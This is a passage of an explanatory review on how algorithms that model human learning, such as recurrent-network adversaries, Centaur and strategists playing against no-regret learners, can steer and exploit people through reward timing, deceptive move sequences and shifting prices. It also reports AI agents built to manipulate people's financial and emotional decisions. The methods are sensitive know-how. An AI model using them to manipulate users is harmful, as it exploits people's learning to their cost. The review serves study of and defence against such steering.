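# How systems that model human learning can exploit people over repeated interactions

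## What it means to exploit someone who is still learning

People who face the same kind of choice many times learn from what happened before. They go back to the shop where they found a bargain and stop opening the app that bored them. A system that offers these choices, such as a shop, a feed or a game, can record how people adjust, predict what they will do next and gradually steer them toward an outcome that benefits its owner. When this leaves people worse off, the system exploits their learning. Game theorists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied this, and much of their work starts from one very small case.

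A volunteer chooses between two buttons 100 times. Some presses pay a cent and the rest pay nothing. Before each press, a program decides whether each button will pay, and the volunteer sees only the result for the button she pressed. The program must assign exactly 25 payments to each button, so neither is worth more than the other. It is designed to get her to press the left button as often as possible. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced an open competition to design payment schedules for this task.

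The volunteer is the *learner*, the party (usually a person) that adapts its choices to the results of earlier rounds. The *strategist* (also called the optimizer, leader or adversary in papers) predicts how the learner will adapt and plans its moves accordingly. The *reward schedule* is the rule that decides which choices earn a reward in each round. The *target share*, called bias in the papers, is the percentage of rounds in which the learner takes the option the strategist promotes. In a task with two equal options, a target share of 50% means no steering.

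To plan ahead, the strategist needs a *learner model*, a statistical model fitted to past behaviour that predicts a person's next choice from their history. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary rewards, then had a second program develop its schedule by interacting with that network. Training the program on people directly would have required far too many of them and taken far too long.

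An *open-loop* strategist fixes its plan in advance and gives everyone the same schedule, chosen from the about 6 × 10^46 that fit the 25-and-25 budget. A *closed-loop* strategist reacts to what each person has just done, so it can adjust for differences between people and for chance variation within a session.

### How one reward changes the next choice

The simplest description of human learning is win-stay/lose-shift: repeat a choice that paid, switch after one that didn't. It takes a memory one round long. Psychologists more often use Q-learning, in which the learner carries a running estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves:

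Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that just arrived. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise (the gap between r and Q) goes into the new estimate. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the estimates into chances:

P(A) = exp(β·Q(A)) / [exp(β·Q(A)) + exp(β·Q(B))]

The sensitivity β sets how closely the learner's choices follow her estimates. At zero she chooses between the two options at random, and at very high values she nearly always chooses the one with the higher estimate.

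Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 3, and both estimates start at 0, so she is equally likely to pick A or B first. She picks A and receives a reward of 1. Her estimate for A rises to 0.3, and the chance that she picks A next time rises from 50% to about 71%. If she picks A again, a reward would raise that chance to 82%, while no reward would lower it to 65%. Now suppose the strategist puts a reward on B in a round in which she picks A. She never sees it, so her estimate for B stays at 0, but the strategist has used up one of the rewards it had to assign to B.

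So the timing of rewards alone can steer a learner's choices. In a shorter task with three rounds and one reward for each option, the strategist can put A's reward in the first round and B's in the last. The same learner then picks A in 56% of rounds on average, because B's reward comes when she already leans toward A and no later round remains in which it could draw her back. If the two rewards are swapped, she picks A in 44% of rounds. She also collects slightly fewer rewards, 0.92 on average compared with 1 if she chose by coin toss. These effects depend on her not seeing the result of the option she didn't pick. If she saw both results every round, the strategist could not hide a reward by placing it in a round when she is likely to pick the other option.

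Dan and Loewenstein ran the 100-round version on a simulated Q-learner. A rule-of-thumb schedule, which used no learner model and put all of A's rewards at the start and all of B's at the end, gave a target share of 55%. An open-loop schedule computed from the right learner model reached 64%, and a closed-loop one reached 70%. When they instead computed the schedules from CATIE, a rival model of choice that was wrong for this learner, the target shares fell to 53% and 52%, below the rule of thumb. At least in this task, a strategist with a bad learner model is close to harmless, so how much to worry depends on how well the available models predict people.

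### How well the models predict people

Win-stay/lose-shift can get even the direction of a reward's effect wrong. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) reports that when 34 healthy volunteers pressed one of two buttons for chocolates and crackers, a reward made them *less* likely to press the same button again. People with depression showed the same pattern. Rewards were rare in this task (even the better button gave a reward on at most one press in four), which may be part of the reason. Plain Q-learning cannot reproduce the result with any setting of α and β, because in that model a reward always raises the value of the choice that earned it. The 71% above therefore describes only a model, and a strategist who assumed it applied to these volunteers would have pushed them the wrong way.

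A recurrent neural network did reproduce the pattern. This kind of network carries an internal state from round to round and updates it after every choice and reward. Researchers don't have to specify the learning rule beforehand, because the network learns it from people's choices. The network also predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than every Q-learning variant in the study.

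In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues compared how well different models predict people's choices. In their task, 862 people chose among four options whose payoffs drifted over time, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. The models were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them. The best of many Q-learning variants predicted 60.6% of choices, and a recurrent network predicted 68.3%. When the researchers kept the Q-learning architecture but let the update take any mathematical form, accuracy rose only to 60.8%. The Q-learning models seem to fall short because people's choices depend on more of the past than one running number per option can hold.

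LaFollette and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, are more hopeful about the update rule. Their automated search for equations found a rule in which a reward counts for less when expectations are low, and a missing reward counts for more when expectations are high. The rule out-predicted the classical models in eight of nine published datasets. The two findings are somewhat in tension, but they come from different tasks and could both be true. A strategist doesn't have to resolve this, since it can fit a network without a theory of how people learn. The network can also be small. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, modelled people under steering schedules with networks of just four hidden units.

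*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, which covers many tasks, whereas the models above each learn one. The team took Llama 3.1, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person actually did. On people left out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks and 0.58 for the original Llama. These scores mean that Centaur gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

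The gain is real but not enormous. The comparison also used a single set of parameters for everybody in each specialised model, whereas a company with a long record of one customer could fit α and β to her alone. Centaur does stand out on tasks absent from its training. On one such task, with three options, it scored 0.42, while the specialised model carried over from the nearest similar experiment scored 0.98 (lower is better).

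In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same transcripts, each on a single graphics processor in at most 49 hours. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter model when predicting new people on familiar tasks. Larger models still did much better on unfamiliar tasks. A firm that watches millions of people make the same choice on the same screen is dealing with a familiar task, so cost is unlikely to stop it from building a learner model.

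An ordinary chatbot is worse at modeling a human learner than one might expect. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well language models predicted 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting people in every model family they tried. In the Qwen family, where they compared generations, the gap widened with newer models. Adding personal details such as age, gender, education and clinical diagnosis to the transcript of a person's session hardly changed the predictions. Someone planning to steer a learner would apparently gain much more from a record of what she did than from details like these.

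All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from everything the person has done so far. To plan a schedule, the strategist has to simulate a whole run, in which the model's own choices become its history. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do well at the first task and badly at the second. A model that simply repeats the last choice predicts most people correctly in most rounds, but when it runs on its own it never switches. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, it predicted a simulated learner's next choices better than the original Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all.

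Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur, playing on its own, earned about the same average score as people on another task, which tests how people balance trying new options against choosing ones they already know are good. But Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices on that task did not improve over the rounds the way people's do. Different sequences of choices can produce similar totals, and a strategist has to forecast the sequence. This weakness should hurt open-loop steering most, because a closed-loop strategist gets a correction from every real choice, even if it practised against a flawed imitation.

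*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It used Centaur to stand in for participants in fifty experiments, had AI agents build theories from the simulated choices, and found that such theories can carry over to real people. But it tested how often people pick each of two options, not how their choices change with experience. Pirolli (2025) raises a different objection in *Not Even Wrong*, that Centaur models behaviour but leaves out cognition. This matters to psychology but would not trouble a strategist, who can use a forecast without knowing what explains it.

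### Three yardsticks for harm

Steering someone is not yet exploiting them. Dan and Loewenstein's own everyday example is a seminar organiser who spreads the best guest lecturers over the term to keep attendance up, and few students would complain. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained one of their strategists to bring about a fair split of money. To call steering exploitation, one has to say what the learner lost, and compared with what. There are three natural comparisons:

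- what the person would have earned from a system that did not model them;
- what they would have earned in equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone;
- what the best reply to the system's actual conduct would have earned (regret and swap regret, two measures from game theory, are versions of this one).

In the button task, a program that scatters its payments at random pays about 25 cents over 100 presses, more or less whatever the person does. The equilibrium figure cannot be lower than 25 cents either, because a person who tosses a coin before every press collects half of the 50 payments on average, however the strategist places them. The earnings from the best reply depend on the schedule. If all 50 payments fall in different rounds, a person who knew the schedule could collect every one. If the two buttons always pay in the same rounds,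 she could collect at most 25.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program that won the competition, and its data show that the yardsticks can give different results. Under the closed-loop schedule, people chose the target option 69.8% of the time. They earned about 25 cents, the same as they would have earned by choosing at random, so they lost nothing by the first two yardsticks.

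By the third they did lose. Participants who divided their presses fairly evenly, with a target share between 40% and 60%, earned 28 cents on average, and the rest 24.6. So the schedule left at least three more cents within reach, many of them on the neglected button in the final rounds. (Cause and effect may run both ways here, since someone who happens to find money on the other button will press it more.)

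To use the first yardstick, we also have to decide which other system to compare with. People who faced the rival entries earned more, 30.6 cents if their choices were fairly even and 28.6 if not, even though the task for every entry in the competition was to steer people's choices. A poor attempt at steering can even pay people well. Under the rule-of-thumb schedule, which puts the left button's payments first and the right button's last, someone who plays win-stay/lose-shift collects 48 or 49 of the 50 payments and presses the left button about half the time.

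Judgments about whether someone has been exploited can differ widely, as a hypothetical subscription shows. The service is worth 10 a month to a customer. The seller charges her 4 a month for two months, until she has stopped checking the price, and then 12 a month for two months. She loses 2 in each of the last two months but still comes out 8 ahead over all four.

| Comparison | Her gain over four months | Verdict on the steering |
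|---|---|---|
| A seller who charges everyone 8 | 8 | no harm |
| Equilibrium with a monopolist, who charges the full 10 | 0 | better off by 8 |
| Best reply: take the two cheap months, then cancel | 12 | worse off by 4 |

The third yardstick is the most sensitive, but it also raises the most false alarms, because people rarely play the best reply to a system they are still learning about. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, people learned less well against an opponent who randomised as game theory recommends than against one with a fixed strategy, and they learned worst against an opponent that adapted by a standard learning algorithm. Such an algorithm adjusts to its own results and needs no model of the learner. A shortfall against the best reply therefore shows that someone had trouble learning, but not that a system planned around her learning. The first yardstick is closest to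 what people ordinarily mean by harm, but it requires a control group, which outsiders can seldom get from a company.

### How this differs from persuasion and personal pricing

Persuasion works by telling a person something. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. It found that agents built to manipulate could shift people's choices and preferences, and that agents given only a manipulative goal could do as well as agents equipped with established psychological tactics. Such manipulation can succeed in one conversation, and it leaves a text that someone can later read and object to. The program behind the two buttons influences a person through the order of payments, without making any claims. Every payment it shows is real,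 and no one can see the pattern from a single round.

Charging by willingness to pay also differs from exploiting someone who is still learning. A shop that charges a customer 40 for a coat because it estimates she would pay that much is relying on what she wants now. This can work in a single sale, even if she learns nothing from it.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the person stops learning. With α at zero, the learner in the worked example picks A half the time under every schedule, so the strategist loses its advantage, but the shop still gets its 40. Real businesses can do both. For example, a shop might sell the first coat cheaply because its model predicts that the customer will then stop looking elsewhere, and charge the full 40 for the next one.

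## What game theory proves about playing against a learner

The strategists in the button task used a detailed model of one kind of learner. Game theorists have asked how much a strategist can gain when it knows far less, perhaps only that the learner does about as well over time as she would have by always repeating her best single action. Their theorems show what is possible under stated assumptions, and auction experiments give some evidence on whether people meet those assumptions.

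### Regret and swap regret

Two players meet for T rounds. In round t the strategist plays action a_t, the learner plays b_t, and she earns u(a_t, b_t). Her *regret* is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round:

Regret = max_b Σ_t u(a_t, b) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

Her *swap regret* is how much more she would have earned by replacing each action, wherever she played it, with the best substitute for it:

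Swap regret = max_f Σ_t u(a_t, f(b_t)) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

Here f is any rule that assigns a substitute to each action. Such a rule can assign the same substitute to every action, so swap regret is never smaller than regret, and it can be much larger. Suppose a commuter drives on 60 days and takes the train on 40. Cycling would have been 10 minutes faster on the days she drove, but 20 minutes slower on the days she took the train. Cycling every day would have taken her 200 minutes longer in all, so she has no reason to regret not doing it. But cycling only on the days she drove would have saved her 600 minutes, and those are included in her swap regret.

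Both formulas hold the strategist's moves fixed. That is accurate for an open-loop strategist, but a closed-loop one would have reacted to different choices by the learner.

A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the other player does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several simple algorithms that achieve this. One of them, exponential weights (or multiplicative weights), essentially applies the softmax rule to the total payoff each action would have given so far. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). No-regret algorithms have to randomise, because an opponent who knows a deterministic learner's rule can reward every action except the one the learner is about to choose.

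Many no-regret algorithms, including exponential weights, are also *mean-based*, which means they nearly always play the action with the best total payoff so far. Formally, if an action's total trails the best total by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks toward zero as T grows.

For the strategist, the benchmark is the *Stackelberg value* V, the most it can earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy to which the learner responds optimally:

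V = max u_S(α, b), over all mixes α of the strategist's actions and all b that are best replies to α

In this formula, u_S is the strategist's payoff. If several replies are equally good for the learner, the formula uses the one the strategist prefers. A shop that posts one price and sticks to it plays this way.

### What a strategist can always get

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a strategist can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner. It plays its Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is better for her than any other by some margin. Every time she replies differently, she adds to her regret. If the margin is 0.05 a round and her total regret is at most 20, she can have strayed in at most 400 rounds. Her total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds,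 so in a long game these lapses hardly matter. (The proof assumes that she has no action for which some alternative always does at least as well.)

This takes no trickery, since the strategist plays consistently and the learner works out her best reply. Earning more than V would be more worrying, because the strategist could do so only if the learner kept failing to give her best reply. Deng and colleagues ruled out earning more than V in three cases.

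The first is a learner with no swap regret. We can group the rounds by the action she played. In the rounds where she played action b, the strategist's moves form some mix, and because she has no swap regret, b was very nearly a best reply to that mix. V is the most the strategist can earn from any mix and a best reply to it, so the strategist earned at most about V per round in that group. The same is true of every other group.

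If the learner has only two actions, A and B, no regret already implies no swap regret. She could change every B to A, change every A to B, or do both. The gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains, so it can't be positive unless one of them is.

In a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, the strategist gains nothing by changing its play over time against any no-regret learner. The learner earns at least what her best single action would have earned against the overall mix of the strategist's moves, and this minimum doesn't depend on the order of those moves.

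The two-action result is consistent with the button task, in which programs pushed the target share well above 50%. Both buttons in that task pay equally often, so pressing left every time is a best reply to payments scattered at random. Since ties go to the strategist, the Stackelberg value already corresponds to a target share of 100%, a ceiling too high to protect anyone.

### A game in which switching pays

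With three actions, even the ceiling can fail to protect a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues proved this with a small game, which Hartline presents in a slightly simpler form. Each cell gives the strategist's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist earns a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Down prefers Mid. Announcing a mix of Up and Down doesn't help. If the strategist plays Up less than half the time, she replies with Mid and it loses 2 a round. If it plays Up with probability p between 1/2 and 10/11, she replies with Right and it earns 2 − 4p, which is never above 0. If it plays Up with probability above 10/11, she replies with Left and it earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

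Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The strategist plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times.

| Rounds | Strategist | Learner | Strategist earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

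During the first half, Mid builds up a debt of 500 without her ever playing it. Once the strategist turns to Down, Mid is her best action, but it works off the debt at only 1 a round and doesn't draw level with Right until the game is over. The strategist collects 2 in each of 450 rounds. (A real mean-based algorithm shifts gradually from one action to the next, so the strategist would earn somewhat less than 900.)

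The learner ends with 0. No single action, played in every round, would have earned her more, so she has no regret. But Mid would have earned her 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which she played Right, so she has a swap regret of 450.

It is less clear how badly the strategist has treated her. She also couldn't have expected more than 0 against a system that tossed a coin between Up and Down. Comparing her result with equilibrium play doesn't settle the question, because the game has many equilibria, in which she would earn anything from 0 to 1,000 over the same number of rounds. Her best reply to the strategist's actual plan was Left for 500 rounds and then Mid, which would have earned her 550. The strategist didn't take its 900 from her, but earning it depended on her passing up that 550.

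The plan is open-loop, meaning the strategist doesn't need to react to the learner's moves, and it works against every mean-based algorithm. A mean-based learner chooses her next move using only her running totals, and a strategist that knows her payoffs can calculate these from its own moves. Deng and colleagues treat the totals as a point in a space with one dimension per action. The strategist's moves shift this point, so finding the best plan becomes a control problem. They left open how to solve it.

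The switch would not work against a swap-regret learner. Hartline describes a standard way to build one, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which keeps a separate record for each action and enters only the rounds in which the learner played that action. When she moves to Right in round 551, the record for Right is almost empty. Mid's earlier losses are in the record for Left, so they no longer count against Mid. Each further round of Down adds 1 to Mid in the new record and nothing to Right, so she soon changes to Mid. If she did so at once, she would finish with about 450, and the strategist would lose about 900.

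### Selling to a buyer who learns

The idea began with a pricing problem in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A seller offers the same buyer one item per round, and her value for it changes from round to round. In the paper's worked example, her value is 0.25 half of the time, 0.50 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 0.25 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

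Now suppose the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds, then charges 1 for the next 600. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate tally of her net gain from buying for each value she may have. When her value is 1, she buys throughout. When it is 0.50, she gains 0.50 from each free item and then loses 0.50 on each one she pays for, so her tally stays positive until the end and she keeps buying. When it is 0.25, she gains 0.25 from each free item and then loses 0.75 on each one she pays for, so she stops buying at that value after round 800. The seller earns 200 from rounds 601 to 800, when she always buys, and 200 from the last 400 rounds, when she buys half the time.

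| Seller's scheme | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| Falling minimum bid, with a buyer who never bids above her value | 350 |
| Free for 600 rounds, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| Several options with staggered free and expensive periods | approaches 600 |

In the last scheme, the seller offers several possible bids, each of which starts out free and later becomes expensive. The seller times these changes so that the buyer takes the item in every round but pays almost the full 600 that the items are worth to her in total. The seller fixes the bids and their timing in advance, without needing to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

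Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying more than an item is worth to her looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer herself cannot tell whether the high prices will last, and hundreds of earlier good rounds give her reason to think they won't.

The scheme works only if she bids above her value, which never helps a bidder in the usual advertising auctions. If she refuses, the seller can still profit from a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, a bid of 0.50 always wins, while a bid of 0.25 wins only after the first 400 rounds. When her value is 1, she keeps bidding 0.50 to the end, because the total payoff from bidding 0.25 never catches up after losing those first 400 rounds.

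Here too, whether the buyer is worse off depends on which fixed price the scheme is compared with. Fixed prices of 0.25, 0.50 and 1 all earn the seller 300, but they leave the buyer with 300, 150 and 0. The scheme with 600 free rounds leaves her with 150, which is less than she would have had at a fixed price of 0.25, the same as at 0.50, and more than at 1. The scheme with staggered periods leaves her with almost nothing, so none of the fixed prices would have been noticeably worse for her.

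Braverman and colleagues also found a way of learning that protects the buyer. In rounds when her value is 0.50, she would have gained 50 instead of 0 by copying what she did at 0.25 and stopping after round 800. If she learns in a way that leaves her no regret about not having acted as she did at lower values, no seller can earn more from her than the best fixed price would bring. This kind of regret resembles swap regret, except that she swaps values instead of actions.

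### How far the defence reaches

Swap regret is exactly the right measure for games without private information. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved the converse of the earlier theorem. If a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a strategist earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg total. They build the game from that sequence. The learner's payoffs follow it, and the strategist's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best swap, which adds up to R/2 over the whole sequence. Against a learner who replies optimally, the strategist earns nothing because no swap would improve the learner's payoff, so the Stackelberg total is zero.

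The converse shows only that there is some game in which the learner can be exploited. That game may require as many as 2^N strategist actions when the learner has N, and it may not resemble any real market. Still, a learner who wants to be safe in every game needs low swap regret.

A learner with private information is harder to protect. In a Bayesian game, the learner has a type that the strategist cannot see, such as a buyer's value for the item. Keeping swap regret low for each type separately does not always protect her, since Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which the strategist still beats the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. Keeping *polytope swap regret* low is a stronger condition, and it is enough to protect her. Polytope swap regret measures what she would have gained by exchanging some plans for others, where a plan specifies what to do for every type.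 Mansour and colleagues conjecture that no weaker condition is enough, but they could only prove that a related condition, low linear swap regret, is necessary. Achieving low polytope swap regret also takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm's running time grows with the number of plans, and there are nearly ten million plans with five actions and ten types.

Even in ordinary games, protection may come slowly. Hartline gives an example in which the strategist earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if the strategist plays Up and she plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because she prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But even with swap regret of only 0.005 a round, she may still play Left half the time, which gives the strategist 0.5 a round. So the guarantee is weakest when a choice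 matters a great deal to the strategist and hardly at all to the learner, as seems true of many small consumer decisions.

### When the strategist does not know what the learner wants

The plans above assume that the strategist knows the learner's payoffs or, as in the pricing scheme, at least how they depend on price. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, a strategist who knows only that the learner is a no-regret learner can't guarantee itself the Stackelberg value. The paper describes two games in which the strategist's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the strategist uses to find out which game it is playing, some no-regret learner can keep it from getting the Stackelberg value in one of the two.

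Some knowledge of how she updates is enough to change this. Suppose both players have two actions, and each adjustment she makes improves her reply to the strategist's last mix of actions. The direction of her adjustment then shows which action she prefers against that mix. The strategist can search for the mix at which her preference flips, halving the range each time, and then play a mix just on the side it wants. If the strategist instead knows the form of her update rule and the size of her steps, it can play each of its actions many times and work out her payoffs from how far she moves. In both methods the strategist observes her probabilities of choosing each action, whereas a shop sees only what a customer chose.

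Earlier work had shown that, against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds a strategist needs to find a nearly optimal fixed strategy grows exponentially with the number of the strategist's actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a sufficiently accurate model of the learner, called a simulator, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially in a large class of games.

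The same work also shows that when the strategist relies on predictions of her payoffs that may be false, no method can in general guarantee her both nearly the Stackelberg value if the predictions are accurate and no regret if they are not. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations are a small example of the same risk, since schedules computed from the wrong model did worse than a rule of thumb.

### Deceiving learners who count past moves

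People may be less careful than a no-regret algorithm. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners who predict the strategist's next move from how often the strategist has made each move so far. The main example is a learner who always plays whatever would have done best against the past moves, with no randomness. The *deception bonus* is how much more the strategist earns from the best sequence of moves than from the Stackelberg strategy.

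In one of their games, the learner wins a point if she matches the strategist's move, a or b, and loses a point to the strategist if she picks the other one. She can also play safe for a tiny reward. The strategist alternates between the two moves, starting with b. When it has played a and b equally often, she plays safe, and neither player gains more than a tiny amount. When b is ahead by one, she plays b, but the strategist plays a and she loses a point. Over 100 rounds the strategist gains about 50 points and never loses one, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

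A no-regret learner would not keep taking this loss, since always playing safe would have avoided it. The difference matters most in zero-sum games, where deterministic counting learners can be exploited but no-regret learners are safe. Ahmadi and colleagues computed the bonus in 500 random games for each setting. It was much larger on average in zero-sum games than in games where the players' payoffs were unrelated, where it stayed low throughout. They suggest that there is less to gain from deception when players have chances to cooperate. If that holds more widely, this kind of steering is most worrying when the system's gain is directly the person's loss.

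Finding the best deceptive sequence is provably intractable in general, and so is getting within any constant factor of the best, even in zero-sum games. But this difficulty doesn't protect the learner in small games. When each side has two actions and the game lasts 100 rounds, an exact method takes on the order of 80,000 steps, which is trivial for any computer. Exact planning is also practical for longer games if the learner remembers only the last few rounds.

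The strategist doesn't need to know which counting rule the learner follows. If it has a list of candidates, it can try them out and, in the long run, earn at least half of the best possible payoff. This result requires a neutral move that gives both sides a payoff of zero, which the strategist can repeat until the learner has forgotten everything else.

### Do people learn like this?

The best direct test is a laboratory experiment on advertising auctions, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016). In it, 120 people bid in groups of five for ad positions, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. Each person had a randomly assigned value per click and could change her bid at any time. Regret fell as people gained experience. Over the last 750 auctions, they earned 10–20% less than they would have with the best fixed bid, depending on the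 auction rules and whether they knew their own value.

Losses varied widely around these averages. People with the highest value lost less than 6% of what they could have earned, and people with the lowest lost more than half, though their losses were less dramatic in coins because they had less to win. Values were assigned at random, so personal differences cannot explain the gap. Nisan and Noti think that bidders with low values, who ought to lose most auctions, found losing frustrating and kept bidding too much. Play also did not settle into an equilibrium. People changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under rules that made it always best to bid one's true value.

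So experienced people with something at stake came fairly close to having no regret, while others stayed far from it. But the benchmark was a fixed bid, so the test does not show whether even the successful bidders had low swap regret, which would protect them. Nobody in these auctions was trying to exploit a learner, and the four rivals in each group were learning too.

In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) tested a looser assumption, that people are more likely to play in ways that leave them with little regret. They hid one payoff of a game and tried to recover it from how people had played. They averaged over all its possible values, weighting each by e^(−λ·regret), where regret is the regret the player would have had if that value were correct. In one game the hidden payoff was 10. The equilibrium assumption gave an estimate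 of 13.7, exact regret minimisation gave 13, and the looser assumption gave about 10.2. Over 108 sessions of two-player games, the typical errors were 3.4, 3.3 and 2.3, in the same order. The looser assumption was also clearly more accurate in the ad auctions.

A strategist can also use this description of people to estimate the payoffs that Zhang and colleagues showed it may be unable to discover. Hartline describes related calculations that a regulator could run on sellers' pricing data.

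Braverman and colleagues cite an analysis of ad auctions on Microsoft's search engine Bing, in which most advertisers' bidding was consistent with no-regret learning. But the analysts did not know what a click was worth to each advertiser, and they counted bidding as consistent if any value per click would make the advertiser's regret low. Hartline also notes that bids in such auctions generally appear to be made by algorithms, so they may be better evidence about bidding software than about people.

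Even a person who did learn like this would rarely play long enough for the theorems to rule out much. In the 100-press button task, the guarantee for exponential weights allows a regret of up to about 17 cents, and it assumes that the learner sees what both buttons would have paid. For a learner who sees only her own result, the best guarantee that Hartline quotes allows 31 cents, which rules out nothing because neither button pays more than 25 cents in total.

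Whether a plan works also depends on whether the learner forgets. Mean-based learners give the first round's payoff the same weight as the last, while a Q-learner gives old payoffs less weight as new ones come in. If the learner in the Up and Down game totals only the last 20 rounds, she changes to Mid about ten rounds after the strategist turns to Down, and the plan that earned 900 loses about 960. A strategist may still be able to exploit a forgetful person, but needs a different plan for her, probably one with shorter cycles, and therefore needs to know how quickly she forgets.

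The learners in these theorems also take no account of who is setting the prices. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) observe in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that regret-minimising programs have no "theory of mind" and never punish or reward another player. A human buyer who has received 600 free items and is then asked to pay 1 may suspect a trick. She can refuse to pay until the price comes down, even at a loss to herself, or leave for good. How often people respond this way, for instance when a program plays an extortion strategy against them, is a question for experiments.

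## Experiments in which a trained system sets people's rewards

The theorems describe learners who follow a known rule, but people follow such rules only roughly. To steer real people, an experimenter can fit a model to records of their choices and use it to plan the rewards, or can work from a hunch about psychology instead. Researchers have tried both in the two-button task, where each button must get 25 of the 50 payments. With both methods, people pressed the promoted button about 70% of the time.

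### Building the adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues used a recurrent network as their learner model and fitted it to records of people doing a task under ordinary rewards. A softmax layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for each possible choice. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ_n Σ_t log π_t^n(a_t^n)

Here a_t^n is person n's choice in round t, and π_t^n(a_t^n) is the probability the network assigned to that choice just beforehand. A choice adds nothing to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 100%, about 0.69 if 50%, and about 2.3 if 10%.

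According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the network for the button task had ten units, and the smallest network had three. The networks were deliberately kept small because a strategist pushes the model into situations that nobody in the training data has faced, where the model's predictions may be poor.

Next they froze the network and trained the strategist, which they call the adversary, to play against it. Before each press, the adversary receives the network's internal state and current probabilities, the round number, and how many rewards it has already placed on each button. It then chooses one of four moves: reward the left button, the right, both or neither. The adversary scores a point if the network then chooses the target button. Over many simulated sessions, the adversary learns to estimate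 how many points each move will bring over the rest of the session, so it can accept a lower chance of scoring now for higher chances later.

The software enforces the budget of 25 rewards per button. Once a button has had 25, it gets no more, and if the number it still has to receive equals the number of rounds left, it gets one in every remaining round. The team tried 18 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to 900,000 iterations, and kept the adversary that steered the network best over 2,000 simulated sessions.

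In the experiment, a new person, rather than the network, presses the buttons. The network updates its state from her presses and their results, and the adversary uses that state to place the next rewards. So the builders of such a system need only records of ordinary behaviour and don't have to try out manipulation on people beforehand.

### How it hid half of the rewards

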